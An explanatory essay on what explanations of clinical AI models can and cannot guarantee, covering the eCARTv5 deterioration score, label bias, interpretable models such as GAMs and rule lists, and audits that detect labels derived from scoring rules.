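# What explainability can and cannot guarantee for clinical AI safety and bias review

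## Clinical AI, explanations and the meaning of a guarantee

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses patient data to produce something a clinician can act on, such as a diagnosis, a forecast, a suggested treatment or a place in a queue. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Patil, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 49 publications, found the most consistent support for systems that read images, such as mammograms and retinal photographs, and some promise in early warning of sepsis and other acute illness.

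Many of these learned rules are too large for anyone to read, so developers often supply an explanation with the output. Hospitals, auditors and regulators often take the explanation as a sign that the system is safe and fair. An explanation can be used to support several different claims, and its value as evidence depends on the claim.

### A deterioration score

Up to 5% of hospital patients suddenly become seriously worse, and staff who notice early can often do more for them. eCARTv5, a commercial product for adult wards in the United States, estimates which patients are at risk. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built and tested. The program uses 97 inputs, including age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, nurses' assessments, the time of day and recent trends. It analyzes them with gradient-boosted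 trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It then produces a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates as new data reach the patient's record.

The developers set the threshold for moderate risk at a score of 93 and for high risk at 97. They tested the model on past admissions to 21 hospitals that were not involved in building it. Of the scores calculated in the 24 hours before a deterioration, 51.8% reached 93. Of all scores at or above 93, only 9% came before a deterioration, so most alerts at that threshold are false alarms.

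A person has to decide how to respond to the score. The model card, AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, describes the score as an aid to help clinical teams identify the patients most likely to deteriorate. The recipient is often a nurse on the rapid response team, the staff who come to a ward when a patient is deteriorating. These nurses received mobile alerts at four of the seven hospital campuses studied in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024).

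To learn from past cases, the model also needs an answer for each one, called the label. For eCARTv5, the label is whether the patient died on the ward or moved straight from the ward to intensive care, within the next eight hours in training and within 24 hours in testing. The developers took it from discharge and transfer records, and could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones.

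### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. One example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), an older tool for the same job. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* describes how staff record breathing rate, blood oxygen, use of extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and add points for abnormal values. If the total is seven or more, they call the rapid response team. An interpretable model can still perform well. When Edelson and colleagues, some of whom developed eCART, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions, eCARTv5 came first, but NEWS did better than the two other commercial AI scores, in one case only narrowly.

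Nobody can follow eCARTv5 that way, and Churpek and colleagues list this among its limitations. People turn to post-hoc explanations for such models. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) names SHAP and LIME as the usual methods. Both estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

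A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all patients. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much each improved the model's trees. The highest breathing rate in the past day came first, ahead of the oxygen delivered, the lowest systolic blood pressure and the heart rate. A local explanation describes one output for one patient. It might show that fast breathing raised the patient's score and a normal blood pressure lowered it.

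In March 2025, the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and devices, asked clinicians, developers, academics and officials why medicine came to expect explanations from AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports three reasons they gave. People are more likely to trust a system when they understand how it reaches its conclusions. If they can examine how it reached a decision, they can find errors and biases before a patient is harmed. Understanding the decision also makes it easier to determine who is responsible when an outcome goes wrong.

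All three reasons assume that the explanation accurately describes the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. Its text can be highly persuasive even though nothing ensures that it matches the computation behind the decision.

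The NEWS points sheet is the calculation itself, so this difficulty does not arise. The explanation of an eCARTv5 score is a separate calculation from the one that produces the score, so researchers have to test indirectly whether the two match, for instance by changing an input that the explanation ranks high and checking whether the score moves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. It treats how to validate an explanation's faithfulness as an open problem.

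### Guarantee, evidence and lead

A guarantee is a claim that holds for every case in a stated class, by proof or exhaustive check, or that holds with a stated statistical confidence. The class matters as much as the proof because the guarantee doesn't cover cases outside it.

No input to NEWS carries more than three points, so a patient needs at least three abnormal observations to reach the seven-point threshold. Arithmetic guarantees this for every patient, but the guarantee covers only the score, and a patient with two badly abnormal observations may be dying without reaching the threshold.

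Statistical guarantees need the same care. In a prospective test on 205,946 admissions, Churpek and colleagues measured the AUROC of eCARTv5 at 0.828, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.827 to 0.829. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROCs at the three health systems in the pooled data were 0.855, 0.873 and 0.817, all outside that interval. The interval applies to more patients from the same mix of hospitals, not to patients at a new hospital.

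Evidence is weaker than a guarantee and far more common. It makes a claim more or less likely without showing that it holds in every case. For example, good results at 21 hospitals are decent evidence that eCARTv5 will rank patients fairly well at another hospital.

A lead is weaker still, because it only gives a reason to check something. For example, a local explanation might show that a patient's score jumped when a lactate result arrived. The lactate may have been high, or the score may have risen just because the test was done, since doctors order it when they are worried. The cause is unsettled until someone investigates. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a set of experiments on language models in clinical decision support, similarly recommends treating the reasons those models cite as hypotheses.

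### Five claims

Five claims tend to travel together when people discuss whether a clinical model is safe:

- The explanation matches the model.
- The labels match the patients' real condition.
- The model works on new patients.
- It works comparably well across patient groups.
- People using it make fewer harmful errors.

They are separate matters of fact, and with eCARTv5 each could hold while the next one fails.

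A perfect explanation of eCARTv5 would state exactly how each of the 97 inputs moved its predictions of ward deaths and transfers to intensive care. In the data behind the model, transfers outnumbered all deaths by three to one, so the label is largely a record of decisions to move people. Malycha, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, call such outcomes proxies for deterioration. They write that the decision to transfer depends on the patient's advance directives, the clinician's opinion, local rules for escalation and the intensive care resources available.

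The gap between transfer and deterioration can be large. In *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked which children at one hospital died, or needed breathing support or drugs to sustain circulation, within 12 hours of moving to intensive care. In their validation data, 207 stays met that stricter definition, including deaths on the ward, and another 241 ended in a transfer with no such event. Some of those 241 transfers may have prevented such an event, so they are not all false labels, but a model trained only on transfers cannot distinguish the two groups.

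Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a patient whom staff rescue in time is recorded in the data as never having deteriorated. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not correct that label.

Even with perfect labels, the model may fail on new patients because hospitals record data differently. The top-ranked input to eCARTv5 is a breathing rate, and one of the three health systems in the validation had more gaps in its breathing-rate trends, probably because staff there recorded the rate less often. That system also had the lowest AUROC. The study does not show that the gaps caused the lower AUROC, but the result is a reason for concern at hospitals with even sparser records.

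A rival product, Epic's Deterioration Index, has performed less well. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, ran it silently at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.685, compared with the 0.801 the vendor had initially reported. The index also consistently overestimated risk. Their definition of deterioration left out emergency team calls, which the index also aims to predict, and this may explain part of the difference in AUROC.

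A model can work on new patients overall and still serve some of them badly. Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 kept an AUROC of at least 0.81 in every group they examined, by age, sex, race and condition. That is reassuring about ranking within each group, but it doesn't show how many patients in each group fall below the alert threshold. In the Epic study, the AUROC was slightly better for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for white patients, yet at a shared threshold the sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags) was only 0.64 times as high. That ratio is based on just 33 deteriorations and could be well off. Sensitivity for patients under 60 was 0.56 times that for older patients. A group whose scores are low overall will show this pattern.

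Small samples can also hide a difference between groups. The model described in *P-WIN deployment*, built for a children's intensive care unit, caught 83% of deteriorations in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The paper reports that the model was fair, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07). But the interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, which is too wide to support a claim of equal performance, let alone guarantee it.

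Finally, a model can be accurate for every group and still leave patients worse off. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that accuracy after deployment does not rule this out. Suppose a treatment helps everyone and everyone now receives it, but clinicians start to withhold it from patients the model predicts will do badly. Those patients then do worse while the rest do as before, which widens the gap in outcomes between them and raises the model's AUROC.

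In a hypothetical ward, suppose that 95 of 100 low-scoring patients and 70 of 100 high-scoring patients survive when they get intensive care as needed. Beds then run short, staff begin to treat a high score as a sign that intensive care is futile, and only 50 of the high scorers survive. Twenty more people have died, yet the AUROC for predicting death from a high or low score has risen from 0.72 to 0.78. If this happens at the same rate in every ethnic group, comparing the groups will not reveal the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose forecasts match the observed rates both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for decisions.

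Trials also give some reason for caution. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury changed what clinicians did but did not improve patient outcomes overall. At the non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. The evidence for eCART is more hopeful, since studies linked an earlier version to lower mortality, but Churpek and colleagues write that version 5 needs its own study of the effect on patients.

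### Three senses of bias

People use the word "bias" for three different faults in a clinical model, and the checks for them differ.

The most familiar kind of bias is unequal error rates, in which the model misses more sick patients in one group than in another, or raises more false alarms. Byrd and colleagues measured this kind. To find it, an auditor needs scores, outcomes and group membership, but doesn't need to know anything about how the model works.

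Biased labels are harder to see. Logan Ellis and colleagues warn that if a hospital seldom admits some group of patients to intensive care, a model may learn and perpetuate that pattern. Bed shortages can also affect the records. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* reports that units with spare beds admitted younger patients than units where beds were scarce. Comparing error rates can miss this problem because the errors are measured against the same labels. For example, if a patient deteriorated, never got an intensive care bed and survived on the ward, a low score for that patient counts as correct.

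The remaining sense is reliance on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The visit stands in for the staff's or family's belief that the patient is dying, and the predictions would become unreliable if visiting habits changed or differed between faiths. In eCARTv5, blood gas and lactate results may also be proxies. Churpek and colleagues note that clinicians tend to order these tests only for patients who are already deteriorating, so the software discards the values after 24 hours. Within those 24 hours, the presence of a result could still stand in for a doctor's concern. If doctors on some ward were slower to worry about patients who spoke little English, those patients would have fewer results on file, and the model could therefore give them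 lower scores.

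## Models simple enough to read in full

A nurse can calculate a NEWS total by hand, so the points sheet is both the model and its explanation. Rule lists, decision trees and generalized additive models are also their own explanations, as long as they are small.

### How they compute an output

A points score adds up whole numbers. Doctors have written hundreds of these scores by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one such algorithm, RiskSLIM. It searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set that best fits past cases, with a penalty for each input that gets points, to keep the score sheet short.

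A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The first rule that fits the patient determines the output, so the order of the rules matters. CORELS, another algorithm in Rudin's paper, looks for the list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total, but this guarantee applies only to the training cases.

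A decision tree is a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to an output. A tree with ten end points has only ten routes to read. eCARTv5 adds up the outputs of far too many trees for anyone to follow.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, uses curves where a points score uses points:

g(E[y]) = Σ f_k(x_k)

Here y is the outcome, say 1 for death and 0 for survival, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. Each x_k is one input, such as age, and the curve f_k gives that input's contribution at every value. The function g converts the probability p to a scale on which contributions add up. For yes-or-no outcomes, the scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A constant term sets the average risk. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

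*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of this kind for patients with pneumonia. The score starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If no other feature changes the score, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27 and the predicted risk is 19%.

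Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each term as a colored grid. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a common modern GAM, builds the curve for each input by adding up many small trees that use only that input, so the reader can look at the curve and ignore the trees.

### Checking every case

Suppose a hospital grades patients with chest infections as high or low risk from four yes-or-no inputs: low oxygen, fast breathing, new confusion and chronic lung disease. It uses this invented rule list:

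1. If the patient is newly confused, high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has chronic lung disease and is not breathing fast, low risk.
3. Otherwise, if oxygen is low, high risk.
4. Otherwise, if breathing is fast, high risk.
5. Otherwise, low risk.

Each rule looks defensible. People with chronic lung disease often live with low oxygen readings, and rule 2 is meant to prevent false alarms about these patients.

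Four yes-or-no inputs allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases, so a reviewer can work out the grade for every one. The hazard to look for is low oxygen graded low risk. Eight of the 16 cases have low oxygen, and the four of those with new confusion come out high under rule 1. The other four are:

| Chronic lung disease | Fast breathing | Deciding rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 | High |
| No | Yes | 3 | High |
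| Yes | Yes | 3 | High |
| Yes | No | 2 | **Low** |

If the reviewer moves rule 3 above rule 2, the model grades all eight low-oxygen cases as high. The old rule 2 then changes no grades, so the hospital can delete it.

The check proves that the corrected list never gives a low grade to a patient whose record shows low oxygen. This holds for every future patient at every hospital that uses the same list.

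The proof does not show that the grade matches a patient's actual risk. A loose finger probe may record normal oxygen in someone who is short of it, or the cut-off for "low" may be in the wrong place. Patients with a low grade may also die of something that none of the four inputs captures. The proof also assumes that every answer is yes or no. If the software accepts blanks, each input has three states, and the reviewer has 81 cases to check.

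Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases, which passes a billion at thirty inputs. For larger models, the model's form often makes the check easier. In a decision tree, a reviewer only needs to follow each route to its end. In a GAM without pair terms, if the oxygen curve never falls as oxygen gets worse, worse oxygen alone can't lower anyone's predicted risk.

A reviewer can also check whether a patient with low oxygen could ever get a predicted risk under 5% by adding up the constant, the lowest point of the oxygen curve within the low range, and the lowest point of every other curve. If the total corresponds to a risk of 5% or more, no patient with low oxygen can get a prediction under 5%. Otherwise, the reviewer has found a combination of inputs that produces one, and can ask a doctor whether such a patient could exist.

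### Pneumonia and asthma

The standard example of a hazard found by reading a model comes from the 1990s. A project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

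Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher. A model trained on these records could have classed them as low risk and led doctors to send them home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma was protective, and they knew several ways to correct this. They dropped the networks because the networks might have learned similar patterns that the researchers didn't know about. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the asthma weight by hand.

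Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets. It had 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also took on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. These were the AUROCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
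| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences between the models on pneumonia are small, and some of them may be due to chance because the test data include fewer than 500 deaths. Still, the readable models performed at least as well as the tree-based ones.

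The GAM had learned the asthma pattern too. A developer can fix this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed both patterns. Caruana explained in a later talk, summarized in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old method had learned no rule about chest pain. Reading a simple model shows what that model learned, but an opaque model may have learned additional patterns from the same data.

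Finding the error in the graph also required a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous. That reader would have missed a harmful pattern that looked sensible. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma patients as average, which still understates their risk without intensive care. Few of them went without it, so the records don't supply the correct value. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the error, because the same pattern holds among the test patients, and the repaired model will probably score slightly worse.

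Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as correct for an insurer. An insurer only needs to forecast deaths under the usual care. The model becomes dangerous when it is used to help decide who gets that care.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and build readable ones.

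Part of her case is that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to its model. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten. This argument is convincing for explanations meant to imitate a whole model, but less so for narrower statements. For example, "With a normal lactate, this patient's score would have been below 93" can be exactly true without replacing the model.

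Readable models also make it easier to allow for facts the model leaves out. A nurse can see that NEWS does not include urine output and consider it separately. Models with many inputs also create more chances for data entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, nearly three forms in four will contain an error. CORELS produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

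Rudin's argument that such small models should exist relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because data are finite, many different models often fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any given task.

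Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives a stricter version in which the deployer must prove that no such readable model exists. It's hard to see how anyone could, because CORELS can rule out a better rule list but not a better GAM or some form that nobody has tried. Rudin's weaker alternative looks more workable. It would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

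### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be readable, especially when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and correcting the data brought bigger gains.

Much of the later evidence on tabular data supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In medicine, Patil and colleagues found that machine learning did not always beat traditional statistical models.

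*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. The models had to identify who had ever had a heart attack, without two inputs that tend to follow a heart diagnosis. An EBM reached an AUROC of 0.8430. The best of the other nine, a pre-trained model for tables called TabICL, reached 0.8440 but took 1,154 seconds to score the same people the EBM scored in a tenth of a second. But plain logistic regression reached 0.8405, so the survey answers seem to contain little that only a complex model could use.

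On other datasets, more complex models do perform better. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for a readable hospital score and 0.94 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. Given one patient who falls and one who doesn't, the readable score assigns the higher risk to the wrong patient about 9 times in 100, and XGBoost about 6 times.

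*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared GAMs with more complex models on ten datasets. On average, the best GAMs tied with boosted trees, but on one set of intensive care records a random forest scored 0.860 and the best GAM scored 0.835. None of those GAMs had pair terms, which might have reduced the difference.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute, arguing that an accurate opaque model with post-hoc explanations gives up little of what the GAM would have shown. Its opaque model scored 0.917 and its GAM, which used smooth curves called splines, scored 0.900. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline GAM was closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to their own model, so a different GAM might have narrowed the gap.

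A poor result from one readable method is weak evidence that other readable methods will also do poorly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was reliably ahead on classification tasks, such as predicting who will die. On clinical tables, then, readable models often perform about as well as black-box models and sometimes score a few hundredths of AUROC lower. Developers can only find out which is true for their data by fitting several models of each kind.

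Readable models are harder to build for images than for tables because a single pixel, unlike a table column, has no meaning by itself. A reader would learn nothing from a points score over pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best performers where data are plentiful, and GAMs as still competitive on tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made major gains in vision. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and that were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so nobody can read the whole calculation.

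Free text raises a similar problem. The readmission model in Caruana's study used summaries of doctors' notes as inputs. Its graphs show how the model used the summaries, but the method that produced them from the notes needs a separate check.

### Models too long to read

The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. At one minute per graph, reading the whole model would take about 74 hours.

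They argue that the model is still intelligible because fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. That helps explain a single prediction, but a term nobody has examined could still contain another pattern like the asthma one and affect a few hundred patients. Since the terms are separate, a program could check them all and list, say, every serious diagnosis that lowers the predicted risk. Doctors could then review the list.

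Developers can also make the model simple enough to read in full, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that classical readable models may oversimplify when inputs interact in complex ways.

### Inputs that share weight

Suppose that in one hospital's records, every patient with chronic lung disease is on home oxygen and nobody else is. A points sheet could give 2 points for the disease and none for the oxygen, or the reverse, or 1 for each, or 3 for the disease and −1 for the oxygen. All four sheets give every past patient the same total, but the last one makes home oxygen look protective. The totals differ only for a patient who has one without the other. Someone with the disease but no home oxygen, for example, scores 2, 0, 1 or 3, depending on the sheet.

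Real inputs are rarely so closely related, but the same thing happens to a lesser extent. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their graphs would change if they added or removed other inputs and retrained the model.

Chang and colleagues show how this can mislead an auditor. They trained two EBMs on records of criminal defendants, one that spreads weight across all the inputs and one that relies mostly on a few strong ones. Their overall error differed by about 0.5%. The first model shows a clear effect of race and the second shows almost none, probably because it captured that effect through correlated inputs. Someone who read only the second model could conclude that race played no part. The second model also did worse for some small groups. Its error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them.

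Deleting a sensitive input from a finished model has the same problem. At one threshold, the EBM that Bin Tareaf and colleagues built detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. When they set every term involving sex to zero, the gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to 4. The remaining gap came from other inputs that differ between men and women.

### Equally accurate models that read differently

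Even with the same inputs, different methods can lead to different conclusions about bias. Chang and colleagues fitted three GAMs of similar accuracy to the defendants' records. One suggested no racial bias in the data and another suggested a lot.

Their intensive care records contain a clearer case. Staff usually didn't measure how well healthier patients were absorbing oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at 332, which could alert a careful reader to the filled-in values. The spline GAM can't produce a sharp drop, so it lowers the curve over a wide range around 332 and understates the risk for patients whose measured values fall in that range. But tree-based GAMs can also show jumps that aren't real, as they did when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve.

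Other kinds of model have the same problem as GAMs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ on which genes matter. Individual decisions can differ too. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses loans that would be refused under one model and approved under an equally accurate one. On a ward, the same patient could be above the alert threshold under one model and below it under another.

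This gives vendors some room to choose which explanation to show. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) call the practice x-hacking and propose a measure of how easy it is. They take all the models that perform within a set margin of the best one and find the input that ranks near the top in importance in the largest share of them. The measure is one minus that share, so a score of 0.6 means that no input ranks near the top in more than 40% of the models. They tested two tools that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets, and found that the most important inputs varied more across H2O's near-best models than across AutoGluon's.

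Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, since experts can pick one that makes sense to them. But a model chosen this way is weak evidence that the experts' view of the disease is right. An auditor who wants to know whether lactate matters for patients, and not just in the model being sold, could check how much its importance varies across all the models that perform about as well.

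## Rules that restate the training labels

A model can be simple, accurate and correctly explained because it has relearned the rule used to create its labels. Suppose a hospital labels patients as depressed if they score 10 or more on a questionnaire, then trains a decision tree on the same questionnaires. The tree finds the cut-off. Its accuracy is close to 100% and its explanation, "score of 10 or more", is faithful to the model, but the hospital has learned nothing new about depression.

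The general form is

y = g(X_R)

Here a rule g assigns the label y using X_R, a part of the recorded data. Training a model to predict y from X_R is therefore circular. A faithful explanation of the model describes g, but it can't show whether g correctly identifies the patients who are ill, because the data contain no other record of who is ill.

### Autism questionnaires

The Q-CHAT-10 is a ten-question form that parents answer about a toddler, and the AQ-10 is a similar form for older children and adults. Researchers have trained models on public collections of these answers and reported accuracies above 95%. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, investigated where that accuracy comes from. They merged 7,129 records (1,054 from toddlers and 6,075 from older children and adults) and applied CLEAR-RD, their procedure for auditing rule-derived labels.

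An auditor first writes down the suspected rule and counts how often it matches the label. In the toddler data, the rule always matched. All 728 toddlers with a score above 3 had the label "yes", and the other 326 had the label "no". In the AQ-10 data, nobody with a score below 6 had the label "yes", but only 1,804 of the 2,880 people with a score of 6 or more did.

Ben Ammar and Karamti then trained models on three sets of inputs. The background data were age, age group, sex, jaundice and family history of autism.

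| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers and background data | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and background data | 0.946 |
| Background data only | 0.766 |

The first result suggests that the AQ-10 label also follows an exact rule. The best models made almost no errors when their inputs included the score, even on the 1,076 people whose labels don't fit a cut-off of 6. The simplest explanation is that whoever made the labels used a higher cut-off. The second result is odder, because a sum of ten yes-or-no answers is easy to learn, so the answers should have been about as useful as the score. In some records, the answers may not add up to the score.

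Even an AUROC of 0.766 overstates the model's performance. In the toddler file, 69% of the labels were positive, compared with 30% in the AQ-10 file, so a model can do fairly well by identifying which file a record came from. The AUROC was 0.615 in the toddler file alone and 0.733 in the AQ-10 file alone. Without the two age inputs, the AUROC on the merged data was 0.536, barely better than chance.

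Post-hoc explanations of a background-only model were easy to misread for the same reason. Shuffling age groups among the records lowered the model's AUROC by 0.19, while shuffling family history of autism lowered it by only 0.01. Another method showed that being a toddler pushed predictions toward autism. Ben Ammar and Karamti warn that this effect partly reflects the two files they merged, but a clinician could attribute it to toddlers alone.

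Four of the sixteen models in the audit also have misleading names. These "prompt-structure simulators" are named after ways of prompting a language model (zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and ReAct), but they are not language models. The zero-shot simulator predicts the average rate for everyone. The chain-of-thought simulator averages the labels of the eight most similar records, with extra weight on the closest, and writes no reasoning. Their scores don't measure how well a language model would do. Ben Ammar and Karamti expect a language model to do about as well as the other models on the background data, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible, since a few facts about a child reveal little about ten answers.

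Testing whether a score above 3 indicates autism takes a different kind of study. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a validation of the Q-CHAT-10 that found a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity (the share of children without autism whom the form clears) of about 89%, and an estimate that 1 in 36 children is autistic. At that rate, 100 of 3,600 children would be autistic. The form, and any model that copied it perfectly, would flag 91 of them and 385 of the other 3,500, so fewer than one in five flagged children would be autistic.

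### A test for circularity

In the autism data, the rule was easy to guess. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, developed a test for data whose labels may or may not come from a rule. The test uses GAMs, additive models with one curve for each input.

Hagmann and Riezler's main medical example is the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The liver grade depends only on bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes from the blood. The grade is 0 up to 1.2 mg/dL, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9, and 4 above that. They took records of 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany, and treated this scoring rule as unknown. The five inputs they considered were bilirubin, two liver enzymes, a measure of clotting and the heart's output.

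The test works as follows:

1. Fit a GAM to every combination of inputs and calculate the share of the deviance that each one explains, D² = 1 − D(model)/D(average). For a numerical grade, D(model) is proportional to the sum of the model's squared errors, and D(average) is the same quantity for a model that gives everyone the average grade. A D² of 1 means that the model reproduces every label.
2. Find the simplest model with a D² close to 1. Bilirubin alone reached 100%. The other four inputs together reached 26%.
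3. Put the other inputs back and look at their curves. If the chosen inputs define the label, the rest have nothing left to explain. The four curves had clear shapes in the model without bilirubin, but became flat lines at zero once bilirubin was there. Hagmann and Riezler call this nullification.

The last step helps to separate an input that defines the label from one that only predicts it well, because adding other inputs to a good predictor usually still improves the prediction.

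A readable model is useful here. The bilirubin curve rose in steps at the official cut-offs, so someone who compared it with the published definition would have recognized the rule.

The test also works on opaque models. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network on 45 inputs, and it gave the correct liver grade for 98.1% of the test measurements. They then fitted GAMs to the network's outputs instead of the labels, using the five inputs most correlated with those outputs. D² was 99% with bilirubin and 70% without it. Including bilirubin again flattened the curves for the other inputs, which showed that the network had relearned the bilirubin table. A hospital could use this test on a vendor's product without seeing its code or training data.

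The result still depends on the auditor's choices. Five inputs have only 31 combinations, but 45 have about 35 trillion, so an auditor has to pick candidates first and may leave out the one that matters. The proof that curves for irrelevant inputs go flat holds only in the limit of infinite data and for rules that a GAM can represent. Auditors also have to decide what counts as close to 1. The kidney grade depends on the worse of two measurements, creatinine and urine output, and the GAM with both reached only 95%. Few patients had high creatinine and normal urine output, so the data contained little evidence about that part of the rule.

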